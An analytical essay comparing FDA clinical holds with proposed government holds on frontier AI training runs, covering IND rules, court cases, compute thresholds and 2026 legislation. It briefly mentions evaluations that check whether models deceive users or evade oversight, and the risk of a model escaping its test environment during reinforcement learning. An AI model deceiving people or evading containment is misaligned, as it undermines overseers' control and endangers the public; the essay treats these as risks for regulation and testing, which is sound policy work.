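# Where the clinical hold analogy breaks down for frontier AI training

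## How a clinical hold works and why it is proposed for AI training

A clinical hold is an order from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that delays a planned drug trial or suspends one already under way. The trial cannot go ahead until the organisation behind it has answered the FDA's stated concerns and the FDA has agreed to let it proceed. Holds are routine. The FDA imposes several hundred a year, and many of the affected trials go ahead within months.

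Some researchers and policymakers want governments to have a similar power over artificial intelligence (AI). A training hold would be a government order to delay or suspend a frontier training run until the developer answers stated concerns. Frontier training runs are the large computations that produce or substantially improve the most capable models. Part of the appeal is that a clinical hold stops trials without banning the drug. FDA must identify the trials that have to stop and give its reasons, and the company then has a defined way to get them restarted. A similar power over AI would give governments an option between banning development and leaving it alone.

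### Filing an application

Before anyone gives an unapproved drug to people in a US trial, a sponsor normally has to file an investigational new drug application (IND). The sponsor is the person or organisation that starts the trial and takes responsibility for it, often a drug company, but it can be a university, a government agency or a single doctor. The IND sets out the overall plan, the protocol (written design) of each study, the results of animal tests and how the drug is made. The sponsor also prepares an investigator brochure, which summarises what is known about the drug for the doctors who will run the trial.

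The requirement comes from the *Investigational New Drug Application* rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR part 312). Those rules divide the testing of a new drug into three phases, which may overlap. Phase 1 is the first use in humans, generally in 20 to 80 people, and mainly concerns side effects and how the body handles the drug. In Phase 2, researchers look for evidence that the drug works, in at most several hundred patients. Phase 3 usually involves several hundred to several thousand people and provides the evidence for weighing benefits against risks.

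An IND takes effect 30 days after FDA receives it, unless FDA imposes a hold first. FDA can also clear the trial sooner. The sponsor does not need a letter of approval to begin the trial. Under FDA's internal procedures, reviewers at its drug center therefore screen every new IND within those 30 days for possible grounds for a hold.

FDA can comment on a trial at any time afterwards. Its comments are only advice, however, unless a hold order comes with them.

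### Grounds for a hold

FDA may place a Phase 1 trial on hold if it makes any of five findings under section 312.42 of the rules:

- The trial exposes or would expose its subjects to "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury".
- The doctors named in the IND lack the training and experience to run the trial.
- The investigator brochure is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
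- The IND lacks "sufficient information required under § 312.23 to assess the risks to subjects".
- The trial concerns a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, and the sponsor has shut out men or women who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or their offspring. Some exceptions apply.

The risk ground and the information ground matter most for the comparison with AI. To use the risk ground, FDA has to judge that a risk exists, is significant, and is unreasonable in the circumstances. FDA can use the information ground without showing that the drug is dangerous, as long as the file is missing information, which the sponsor then has to provide.

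In Phases 2 and 3 the same five grounds apply, and FDA may also stop a trial whose plan is clearly too poorly designed to meet its objectives. FDA has this additional ground because, while it reviews an IND in every phase to protect subjects' safety and rights, in the later phases it also checks that the trial can produce usable evidence about the drug.

FDA has wider discretion over trials that are not designed to be "adequate and well-controlled", the regulatory phrase for a study that can properly show whether a drug works. It may hold such a trial because the trial is drawing patients away from a better-designed one, because another available drug has shown a better balance of benefit and risk, or because the FDA Commissioner decides that the trial would not be in the public interest. These grounds do not require danger to the people in the trial, but they do not apply to well-designed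 trials.

The usual reasons for a hold are more technical than the legal wording suggests. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives examples such as impurities that could harm health, a product that will not stay chemically stable for the length of the trial, and too little animal data to support the planned dose. It also includes a trial that would dose every subject at the same time with a product that has a high potential for an unpredictable acute reaction. The remedy is to stagger the doses, so that investigators can see a bad reaction in the first subject before they dose the others.

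FDA wrote these procedures into its regulations in 1987. FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* records that several commenters supported codifying holds, while a number objected to the proposed grounds and to the procedures for imposing them.

### From the order to the restart

When FDA sees a deficiency that might justify a hold, it first tries to resolve it with the sponsor, though it may skip this step if patients face immediate and serious risk. If the talks fail, the director of the FDA division reviewing the drug, or someone acting for the director, issues the order, which can be done by telephone. The order must identify the trials it covers and briefly explain the reason. FDA must then send a written explanation as soon as possible and within 30 days.

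Under a clinical hold, nobody may receive the drug in a trial that has not begun. In an ongoing trial, the sponsor may not recruit new subjects and put them on the drug. Patients already taking it should come off it unless FDA specifically lets them continue for their safety.

A sponsor seeks to end a hold by submitting a complete response, a written answer to every deficiency FDA has listed. Once FDA has the response and a written request to lift the hold, it has 30 days to reply with reasons. Congress set that deadline by statute, and FDA then amended its rule to match. FDA's internal procedures allow three replies. FDA can continue the hold because the response leaves deficiencies open or reveals new ones. It can let trials proceed with specific restrictions, which turns a full hold into a partial one. Or it can lift the hold altogether.

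A new trial may begin if FDA stays silent for 30 days, but a trial on hold may not restart until FDA has notified the sponsor, even if FDA misses its deadline. A sponsor who disagrees with the reasons for a hold can ask FDA to reconsider. A few have gone further, including the biotechnology company Regenxbio, which sued FDA in November 2019 over holds on two programmes, arguing that the agency had given no advance warning and no reasoned explanation. FDA removed the hold in January 2020.

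Holds have no fixed maximum length. If every trial under an IND has been on hold for a year or more, FDA may choose to move the IND to inactive status, after giving the sponsor 30 days to argue against it. To resume trials under an inactive IND, the sponsor submits new plans and protocols and waits another 30 days. After five years of inactivity, FDA may terminate the IND.

FDA can also terminate an IND, which is more severe than a hold. The sponsor must then end all trials under the IND and recall or dispose of the unused drug. FDA normally has to propose the termination in writing, invite a reply within 30 days, and offer a hearing if it rejects the reply. It can terminate at once only if continuing the trial presents an immediate and substantial danger to health, and the sponsor can then ask for a hearing on reinstatement. FDA generally tries informal talks or a hold first.

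A hold can also be partial, stopping some trials, or parts of a trial, while the rest continue. CancerNetwork's *FDA Issues Partial Clinical Hold on Lorigerlimab Trial in Gynecologic Cancers* describes a typical case. In MacroGenics's Phase 2 trial of the drug lorigerlimab, four patients had serious safety events, including one treatment-related death. MacroGenics paused enrollment itself and notified FDA, which then imposed a partial hold based on the company's information. No new patients could join, but those already enrolled could keep receiving the drug.

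### How often FDA imposes holds, and for how long

Most new applications pass without a hold. In fiscal year 2013, FDA's drug center received 1,410 initial INDs and placed 125, or 8.9 percent, on hold during the first 30 days. More than half of the 125 became active within a year. Manufacturing problems were the most common reason for a hold, followed by problems with the trial and then animal toxicology. Rates and reasons differed little between commercial and academic sponsors, or between rare and common diseases.

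Those figures are old, but the National Center for Health Research, a US research group, still cited them in its 2026 comment to FDA, *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program*, as evidence that the 30-day review is not a major barrier. The group also asked FDA to publish current data on the causes of delay.

Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023), an article in a trade publication on drug regulation, gives more recent counts for holds of all kinds. FDA's drug center had 380 holds (259 full and 121 partial) in fiscal year 2022, the most in 12 years and up from a low of 198 in 2012. FDA's center for biological products, which handles vaccines and gene therapies, had 115 holds in calendar year 2022. Seventy of them concerned cell and gene therapies, down from 147 in 2018.

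The 380 and the 125 are not evidence that holds have tripled, because the 125 covers only new applications in their first month, while the 380 is a total that includes partial holds. Judging whether any given trial has become more likely to face a hold would also require the number of INDs open in each year.

Holds usually last for months. A hold on Sarepta's gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease ended after two months in 2018, a partial hold on Gilead's cancer drug magrolimab lasted from January to April 2022, and a partial hold on bluebird bio's sickle cell treatment lasted a year. Among 39 cancer-drug holds that became public between 2016 and 2021, those over toxicity took a median of 74 days to resolve, and those over manufacturing took a median of 108. These cases may not be typical, because the public generally learns of a hold only when the sponsor discloses it.

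Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA associate commissioner, told Pink Sheet that FDA may begin its questions on the 29th day and that after three to five rounds "some trials never go off clinical hold". Members of Congress complained in 2023 that the biologics center was imposing holds over issues that a conversation might have resolved. Peter Marks, who then ran the center, pointed to the growing number of trials, to inexperienced sponsors and to applications missing key information, and acknowledged that the center's workload also played a part.

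The possibility of a hold affects how sponsors behave even before FDA imposes one. In FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), Karim Mikhail, then acting director of the biologics center, wrote that sponsors who fear a hold routinely submit more data than FDA needs, which delays their trials. FDA now hopes to impose fewer holds by catching problems earlier. In September FDA (2026) opened applications for a pilot programme that pairs companies with research institutions while they prepare an IND. FDA keeps its power to impose holds under the pilot. Its *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026) states that FDA alone decides whether a trial may begin, and Wicks (2026) explained in *FDA’s Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* that the formal 30-day review does not change.

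### What happens in a frontier training run

A trained AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights. To run a language model, a computer uses the weights and a piece of text to calculate a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can do this.

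Training sets a model's weights. It begins with pretraining, in which the weights start out roughly random and the training program works through an enormous collection of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the program scores the error as −log p, which is near zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p falls. The program then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. A frontier developer repeats this over trillions of tokens, on many thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months.

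Engineers often describe the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations. For the most common model design, this is roughly six operations per weight per token, or C ≈ 6ND, where C is the total, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Frontier runs have since grown far larger. The count is convenient for lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before a run begins, but it is only an indirect measure of what the finished model will be able to do.

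At intervals during the run, the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the other data needed to resume from that point. Checkpoints began as a precaution against hardware failure, because chips fail often in a cluster of that size and without a saved copy every serious failure would send the run back to the start. A checkpoint also lets the developer pause deliberately and resume later, test the unfinished model, or train the same model further in two different directions.

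A pretrained model can continue almost any text but is not yet a dependable assistant. Developers usually train it next on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts its weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. A computer can score some attempts, for example by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer or by running the code the model wrote. People or other AI models score others. Developers now rely heavily on RL to build models that can carry out long tasks on their own.

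Developers test models during and after these stages, sometimes with outside evaluators. Some tests measure useful abilities, and others measure dangerous ones, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Tests also check for signs that the model deceives its users or evades oversight.

Then the model goes into use, often inside the company first. During this internal deployment, staff can use the model extensively to write software, run experiments and help build its successor. Release to the public comes later, if at all. Most leading US developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights for anyone to download.

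AI training doesn't follow a strict order. A developer can put one pretrained model through several rounds of reinforcement learning, use an early version internally while training continues, and keep training a model after releasing it to the public. The process has no official phases like the three used in drug testing.

### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

The idea is older than current AI systems. The lawyer Andrew Tutt argued in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) that lawsuits and criminal law would be poorly suited to regulating complex algorithms, and that a federal agency should review the most dangerous ones before they reached the market.

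The idea of FDA-style regulation of AI drew wide attention in 2023, after the success of ChatGPT. At a US Senate hearing that May, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a safety review like FDA's before companies deployed AI systems widely. At the same hearing, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a new agency that would license AI efforts above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence. Later that year, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew detailed lessons from FDA in *Safe before sale*. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell have since examined when approval regulation could work for AI. Several bills in Congress would give a federal regulator power over frontier models.

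Other proposals would stop training itself. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. The pause would have applied to all developers, without findings about any particular one. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed something closer to a clinical hold in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). They argued that governments should be ready to halt the development of exceptionally capable models in response to worrying abilities.

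Opponents object to the idea itself as well as the details. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2023 that licensing would fail because the cost of training a model to a given level of ability keeps falling, and that it would concentrate the industry in a few companies. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, also warned about the concentration of power and wanted governments to regulate the uses of AI instead of its development. IBM's Christina Montgomery similarly favoured regulating uses at the 2023 Senate hearing. These critics think a training hold targets the wrong thing because the harm depends on how people use a model.

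People who invoke FDA often do not distinguish between its power to stop a trial and its power to refuse to approve a drug for sale. Tutt and Marcus had in mind something like the power to refuse approval, a check on products before they reach the public. For AI, this would be a power to block release. By the time a regulator used it, the developer would have a finished model and could keep using it internally unless the law also covered internal use.

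A power to stop training applies earlier than a block on release, so it can keep a developer from completing a model. It also covers the period when the company is already using a model internally while still training it. However, the regulator has less evidence. Before a run begins, it has only the developer's plan and what the developer has learned from earlier and smaller models. Partway through, evaluators can test a checkpoint, but further training may change what the model can do.

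The comparison between a clinical hold and a training hold depends on five points: the legal requirement that gives a hold its force, whom the activity puts at risk, what still exists after a stop, what evidence can start and end a hold, and what happens when one developer stops while others, at home or abroad, continue.

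## The legal gate behind a hold

Sponsors obey clinical holds because giving people an unapproved drug is already illegal, and only the IND makes a trial lawful. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* forbids anyone to introduce a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. A trial drug has no such approval, yet the sponsor has to ship it to the hospitals that will use it. Once an IND is in effect, the drug is exempt from the ban for the trial. The Code of Federal Regulations still gives the IND's older name, "Notice of Claimed Investigational Exemption for a New Drug".

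A hold prevents this exemption from taking effect, or suspends it for the trials FDA names. A sponsor who continued anyway would again be subject to the original ban, so FDA does not first have to persuade a court that the trial is dangerous. No such ban applies to AI training. To stop a training run, a government would need a law that makes the run illegal or gives an official the power to stop it.

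The drug ban also applies at a later stage than a training hold would. A company can invent a drug, make it and test it on animals without an IND. It needs one only to give the drug to people. Training a model is closer to making the drug, which FDA has no comparable power to stop.

FDA also controls whether the sponsor can sell the drug. During trials the sponsor may not market it, and needs FDA's written authorisation even to charge patients for it. To win approval, the sponsor must send full reports of its studies to the same agency that can impose a hold. Drug companies usually have other products in development. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that the newest drugs tend to earn the most, which gives even a profitable company strong reasons to stay on good terms with the regulator. An AI developer does not need a US regulator's approval to sell access to a model,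 and it can benefit from using the model internally before selling access.

### How FDA learns of problems

Most of what FDA knows about a trial comes from the sponsor. The IND describes the drug, its active ingredients, its chemical structure if known, and how patients will take it. Each protocol gives the planned number of patients, the maximum dose, how long each patient will take the drug, and how doctors will watch for side effects. A sponsor that wants to raise the dose, lengthen the treatment or add many more patients must first send FDA an amendment and get an ethics board's approval. If a change removes an apparent immediate hazard to patients, the sponsor can make it right away and tell FDA afterwards.

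The sponsor must also report potential serious risks to FDA and to all the investigators it supplies with the drug. The Code of Federal Regulations' *IND safety reporting* section gives it at most 15 calendar days after it decides that the information qualifies. For an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused, the limit is seven days after the sponsor first receives the information, so deliberating doesn't extend the deadline. The duty also covers findings from animal tests, other companies' studies and reports from abroad.

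Under these rules, a reaction is "unexpected" if the investigator brochure does not list it, or lists only a milder or less specific form. If the brochure mentions only hepatitis or raised liver enzymes, for example, hepatic necrosis (death of liver tissue) is unexpected. The sponsor's reporting duty therefore depends partly on its own predictions. An AI regulator would need a similar baseline, such as a written forecast of what the model should be able to do at each stage of training. Without one, a developer could describe almost any new ability as normal progress.

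Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research. Those commitments applied after FDA had already given the companies the approval they wanted. The figure does not measure compliance with holds, but it suggests that reporting duties are weaker when no decision depends on them.

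### What happened when a company sued

Courts can review a hold, as one did in *Vanda Pharmaceuticals v. FDA*. Vanda was testing tradipitant, a drug for gastroparesis, a disorder in which the stomach empties too slowly. According to *Court Sides With FDA in Vanda Clinical Hold Suit* (Mezher, 2020), the company asked in April 2018 to extend a four-week Phase 2 study by 52 weeks. FDA replied that it lacked the safety data to support use beyond three months, and Vanda cut the extension to eight weeks. Vanda then asked for the 52 weeks twice more. In December 2018, FDA put a partial hold on the long extension until Vanda had completed a nine-month toxicity study in animals other than rodents, which in practice meant dogs.

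Vanda sued in February 2019. It argued that FDA had given no adequate scientific basis for the hold and had treated non-binding international guidance as law. FDA asked the court to send the matter back, reconsidered it, and kept the hold with a fuller explanation. FDA wrote that the existing animal studies showed troubling signs of toxicity, and that it needed to know whether those signs grew worse over a longer period before people took the drug for a year.

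The court ruled for FDA on 31 January 2020. Judge Bates wrote in *Memorandum Opinion* that FDA had imposed the hold because it could not properly assess the risks of long-term tradipitant use. FDA did not have to show that the drug had harmed anyone.

In *Paw Shucks*, a lawyer's commentary on the case, Koblitz (2020) found the result unsurprising because courts normally defer to FDA on scientific questions. The judge also held that the legal authority for the hold came from FDA's regulations, not the guidance. Vanda had questioned whether tests on dogs predict harm to people, but the law on drug testing already assumes that animal results are informative. The judge told Vanda to take that complaint to the people who write the rules. He also noted that the company had not used FDA's procedure for resolving disputes.

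Vanda later used that procedure for a different partial hold, which limited patients in a motion sickness study to 90 doses. American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Lifts Partial Clinical Hold on Tradipitant for Motion Sickness* reports that FDA agreed to treat motion sickness as a short-lived condition, dropped its demand for another six-month dog study and lifted the hold. The gastroparesis dispute continues. Vanda sued again in April 2026 over a partial hold on long-term research in patients with that condition, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vanda Sues FDA Over Suspended Drug Study for Stomach Disorder* (2026).

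An AI regulator could not count on winning a case like Vanda's under current law. FDA could point to a regulation that made missing information a ground for a hold, and to a legal framework that required animal tests. If the US government halted a training run because the developer had not tested enough, the developer could reasonably ask which law required the tests. Congress would need to specify the tests and decide whether results from smaller models or earlier checkpoints count as evidence about the finished model. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law after the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, so a vague statute would be risky.

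### The conditions that make approval work

Carpenter and Ezell call FDA's system "approval regulation", in which a regulator requires a company to run tests before taking a further step and uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. They argue that the system suits drugs because the product and the companies are identifiable, established tests can measure the risks, and the regulator can see the testing and development and stop people from operating outside the rules. AI training meets some of these conditions much better than others.

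**The product.** A drug is a particular molecule, so researchers can pool results from thousands of patients who took it. A model is harder to define because its developer can train it further, a customer can adjust its weights, and other software can give it new tools. Each change may alter the risk, so a regulator would have to decide which changes produce a new model that needs a new decision, and how far test results for one version apply to the next. I expect a legislature to have more trouble with this condition than with any other.

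The condition about companies holds fairly well for now. The leading developers are well known, and the rising cost of frontier runs has kept their number small. Carpenter and Ezell noted in 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic already had staff who documented how they assessed catastrophic risks, though drug companies have whole departments that deal with the regulator. The number of AI developers could grow if better methods make training cheaper, or if smaller organisations learn to improve existing models substantially.

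Many outsiders know when a drug trial is happening, because it needs hospitals, doctors, an ethics board and patients. An AI company can test a model on its own computers without anyone else knowing. It may not write the results down, and it has commercial reasons to share little. A regulator could therefore see the model and some of its test results but miss the result that mattered.

A large pretraining run is hard to hide completely because it needs many chips and a lot of electricity and money. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that companies that supply computing power could detect unreported runs. This works less well when the developer owns the data centre. Even an accurate meter would show only that the chips were busy, not whether they were training a model, running experiments or answering customers' questions.

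**Enforcement.** A regulator has to be able to detect violations and punish someone for them. It could do this with a large domestic company, which has assets and customers to lose, but would find it much harder if the work moved abroad.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that enforcement and the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk are the greatest obstacles to approval regulation for AI. They add that they have not shown it to be impossible, since new policies or industry changes could supply the missing conditions.

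### What an AI filing would name

*Certified Safe* (2024) gives the most detailed answer, in a proposal based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft types. A developer would need a training authorisation before starting a run above a large computing threshold. The application would describe the model, give a timeline, estimate how the model's abilities would progress, and let the regulator verify the agreed safety and security measures. During training, the regulator would list what the developer had to demonstrate before deployment, and the developer would plan an experiment for each item.

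Such a filing would resemble an IND, and its capability estimates would be the baseline for identifying surprises. The weak point is the threshold that determines who has to file, which *Certified Safe* itself lists among the main challenges.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why a computing threshold designed around pretraining can miss gains that come from other methods. Lawmakers chose computing thresholds when larger pretraining runs were the main source of new abilities. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used 10²⁶. Developers have since gained a great deal from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer before they answer.

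By the C ≈ 6ND rule, pretraining a hypothetical model with 200 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold and well below Biden's. If the developer then used another tenth of that computation for reinforcement learning, the total would rise to about 2 × 10²⁵ and cross no new threshold, although the model might have become far better at writing software or breaking into computers. Letting the finished model reason for longer when it is used would add nothing to the training total.

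Lawmakers can fix part of this by counting all the computing power used to train a model. The EU Act refers to the cumulative computing power used for training, though Caputo thinks that wording would have to be read very broadly to cover reasoning models. California's 2025 law on frontier AI is more explicit and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Neither approach accounts for improvements that come from the software around a model.

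A regulator could also require the filing to cover the developer's whole programme for a model, including later training and internal use, rather than a single run. The developer would then have to amend the filing when it changed something important. Engineers adjust training constantly, so a duty to report every change would be unworkable. The drug rules offer a sensible precedent, since a Phase 1 protocol must detail only the elements critical to safety, and the sponsor can report other design changes annually. For AI, the critical elements might include the total computing budget, any training on dangerous skills, the schedule of tests and the number of staff or AI agents with access to the unfinished model.

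### The law in December 2026

No U.S. federal law requires a developer to get permission before training a model. Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, which the publication Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a much more restrictive bill, which Reason described in a November 2026 article on Sanders' "Superintelligence" ban.

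| Measure | Status | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Release: the European Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Reporting, including on internal use; no power to stop training or release |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Reporting of safety incidents |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Government could block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards |
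| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Release: advanced models would need approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Training: government could limit how fast capabilities grow |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed | Training: a pause on advanced AI development |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Companies' internal controls |

The EU AI Act has the closest equivalent to an investigational new drug application (IND). A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, and it may learn this before training ends. However, the Act does not apply to research and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission's strongest powers concern the model's availability, so it could keep a model from European customers while the developer continued training it.

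California requires safety reports similar to those the FDA receives, but state officials cannot order a developer to stop training because a report is alarming. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The state can seek fines from companies that break these rules.

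The SAFE AI Act is the federal proposal closest to a training hold because it would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on the growth of capabilities. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. The Sanders and Casar bill would stop more training, but it is a general pause and, unlike a hold, includes neither findings about a particular developer nor a defined way to restart.

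The proposals also differ over who has to go to court. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in October 2026. Vanda, by contrast, had to persuade a judge that FDA was wrong after the agency had already stopped its study.

Anthropic's chief executive has since gone further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation with required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and government power to block risky training. He wants states to remain free to go further in most areas and companies to stay liable for harm even when they comply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed on both points and added that liability alone is not enough.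 FDA approval has long existed alongside lawsuits over drugs, so a legal gate for AI would not have to replace liability.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, adds some outside scrutiny in the meantime. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor could find that a company had ignored its own safety rules, but the commitments are voluntary, and a company that broke them would still be free to train.

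### Embedded evaluators in place of a filing

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei writes that Anthropic committed to the idea earlier in the autumn and has begun working with some evaluators, and that the Accord advocated similar steps for the rest of the industry.

In some ways evaluators could learn more than FDA does from an IND. FDA's reviewers mostly read what the sponsor sends them. An evaluator with good access could watch engineers change a run, see test results before managers decide what to disclose, and notice when staff start relying on an unfinished model. Such access would suit AI training, where plans can change faster than a company could file amendments.

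Access alone would not give the evaluators a clear standard, though. FDA can compare a trial with its protocol, and may move to terminate an IND if the sponsor is running the trial in a substantially different way. Without a written plan for the run, an evaluator can say that something looks worrying but not that the developer has departed from what it promised. If the developer filed a short plan, evaluators could check what it does against that plan.

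Evaluators at an AI company would also need to report to someone who could act. Bank examiners, for example, work for agencies with legal powers over the banks. Carpenter and Ezell note that US government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners as of May 2022, and that regulators see hundreds or even thousands of indicators for each institution every quarter. Evaluators who have only the company's permission to be there can warn its managers, but the managers can decide to continue.

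### Whether lawmakers could build the gate

Supporters of a training hold can reply that drugs once had no gate either. The federal drug law of 1906 let the government inspect products and remove them from the market, but did not require approval before sale. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine containing diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The company had checked the medicine's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died. As *Certified Safe* recounts, Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale, although FDA had only 60 days to object. After the thalidomide disaster, amendments in 1962 gave FDA 180 days and required companies to show through trials that their drugs worked.

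Holds became part of the statute later still, in 1997, when Congress wrote into law several procedures that FDA already had in its regulations. An AI regulator could develop the same way, starting with registration and reporting and gaining the power to stop training runs once officials knew what to look for.

This reply is persuasive because regulation created some of the conditions that Carpenter and Ezell describe. Drug trials are easy to observe partly because sponsors must register them with FDA. Congress could likewise require AI developers to register large training runs, keep records and name a responsible official. It would have far fewer companies to deal with than FDA does, since the six in the December commitments include most of the leading US developers.

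The reply works less well for the problem of definition. Drug regulators could define a drug by its molecular structure, but lawmakers would have to choose where one AI model ends and the next begins. They would probably have to revise that choice as training methods changed.

The other difficulty is that approval regulation takes time to develop. For drugs, it took most of a century, and two of its largest advances followed disasters. Carpenter and Ezell warn that learning by experience is a poor plan for the most severe AI risks, because the world might struggle to recover from the first disaster.

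## Who is exposed: trial subjects and the general public

A clinical hold protects trial subjects, whom the doctors can list by name. Each has agreed to take part after hearing the known risks, and the doctors check each one for side effects. If the drug turns out to be poisonous, it normally harms only those who took it, and a hold keeps their number from growing. A training hold would mostly protect people who have never heard of the training run.

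### Six volunteers in London

The TGN1412 trial is among the best-known cases of a first test in humans going badly wrong. TGN1412 was an antibody, a protein that binds to a particular target in the body. It activated T cells, which direct much of the immune response, and the German company TeGenero developed it in the hope of treating leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. On 13 March 2006, six healthy young men received the drug and two others received a placebo at a private trials unit in the grounds of Northwick Park Hospital in London.

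All six men became gravely ill. *TGN1412*, a review of the case, explains that their T cells rapidly released cytokines, signalling molecules that drive inflammation. Within hours they had fever, very low blood pressure, and failing lungs and kidneys, according to *Immunopathogenesis and treatment of cytokine storm in COVID-19*. Intensive care doctors kept all six alive, although *Living in LALA land?* notes that some had permanent injuries.

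Animal tests had given little warning. The trial team set the first dose at a small fraction of the amount that appeared safe in monkeys, but the drug was far more potent in people, possibly because its target differs slightly between the two species. The monkeys had released low levels of cytokines, which *TGN1412* lists as a sign that should have prompted more caution. The team also infused the men about ten minutes apart, so all six had the drug in their blood before anyone understood its effect on the first. In its procedures, FDA warns against dosing everyone at once, and a British inquiry under Sir Gordon Duff later recommended leaving time between subjects.

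The drug harmed only six people. Its effects could not spread from person to person, the two men on placebo did not have the reaction, and TeGenero never gave the higher doses it had planned for later groups. British regulators had authorised the trial, but they could do nothing for the six men once the infusions were over. The small size of the first group limited the harm more than any regulator did. Doctors were watching that group, so they knew within a day that the drug was dangerous.

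### The people a training run could affect

Unlike a clinical trial, a training run has no defined group of subjects. The people a dangerous model might harm include its users, the owners of any computers it can reach, and the victims of anyone who misuses it. In the scenarios that most worry supporters of a training hold, they include everyone. A developer can't state the maximum number of people exposed before the run begins, and it can't seek consent from people it can't identify. Members of the public also can't withdraw from the risks of someone else's model the way subjects can leave a trial at any time.

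The number of people a training run directly puts at risk depends on its stage. During pretraining, the model only predicts text and takes no actions, so the immediate danger to outsiders is small unless someone steals the weights. At this stage, the model is like an untested drug in a laboratory flask. During reinforcement learning, the model may run code and use other software for hours at a time, and tests of its hacking ability give it a target to attack. Outsiders then depend on the developer to keep the model inside its test environment.

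A hold during pretraining would protect people mainly from what the finished model might do later. A hold during reinforcement learning or testing could also protect them from what the model is already doing, which is closer to the FDA stopping a trial subject's next dose.

### Bystanders in drug research

Drug research can also endanger people who never enrolled. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* pointed out in 2008 that US federal research regulations mention only risks to subjects. A study that changes something in a volunteer's home, for example, may affect everyone else who lives there.

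Research ethicists call these people bystanders. The bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman drew attention to them in a 2005 paper on medical research and risk. In 2007, the philosopher Daniel Hausman examined whether ethics boards, the committees that review research on people, should address risks to third parties. The argument for leaving these risks out is that the regulations do not mention them, but the ordinary duty to avoid harming others would apply whenever researchers can identify a risk and prevent it.

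The problem is most obvious in challenge trials, where researchers deliberately infect volunteers to study a disease or test a vaccine. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* notes that US standards set no specific limit on the risk to nonparticipants and do not require their consent. It cites the legal scholar Holly Fernandez Lynch, who finds this hard to reconcile with the apparent moral equality of participants and nonparticipants.

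Researchers have ways to protect bystanders. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes keeping volunteers in strict isolation until they are no longer contagious, which can reduce the risk to outsiders almost to zero but burdens the volunteers. Health authorities can also look for infections in the surrounding area and use genetic tests to check whether a strain came from the trial. Similarly, AI developers isolate models from the internet during many tests, and investigators who find an intrusion try to trace it to a particular model.

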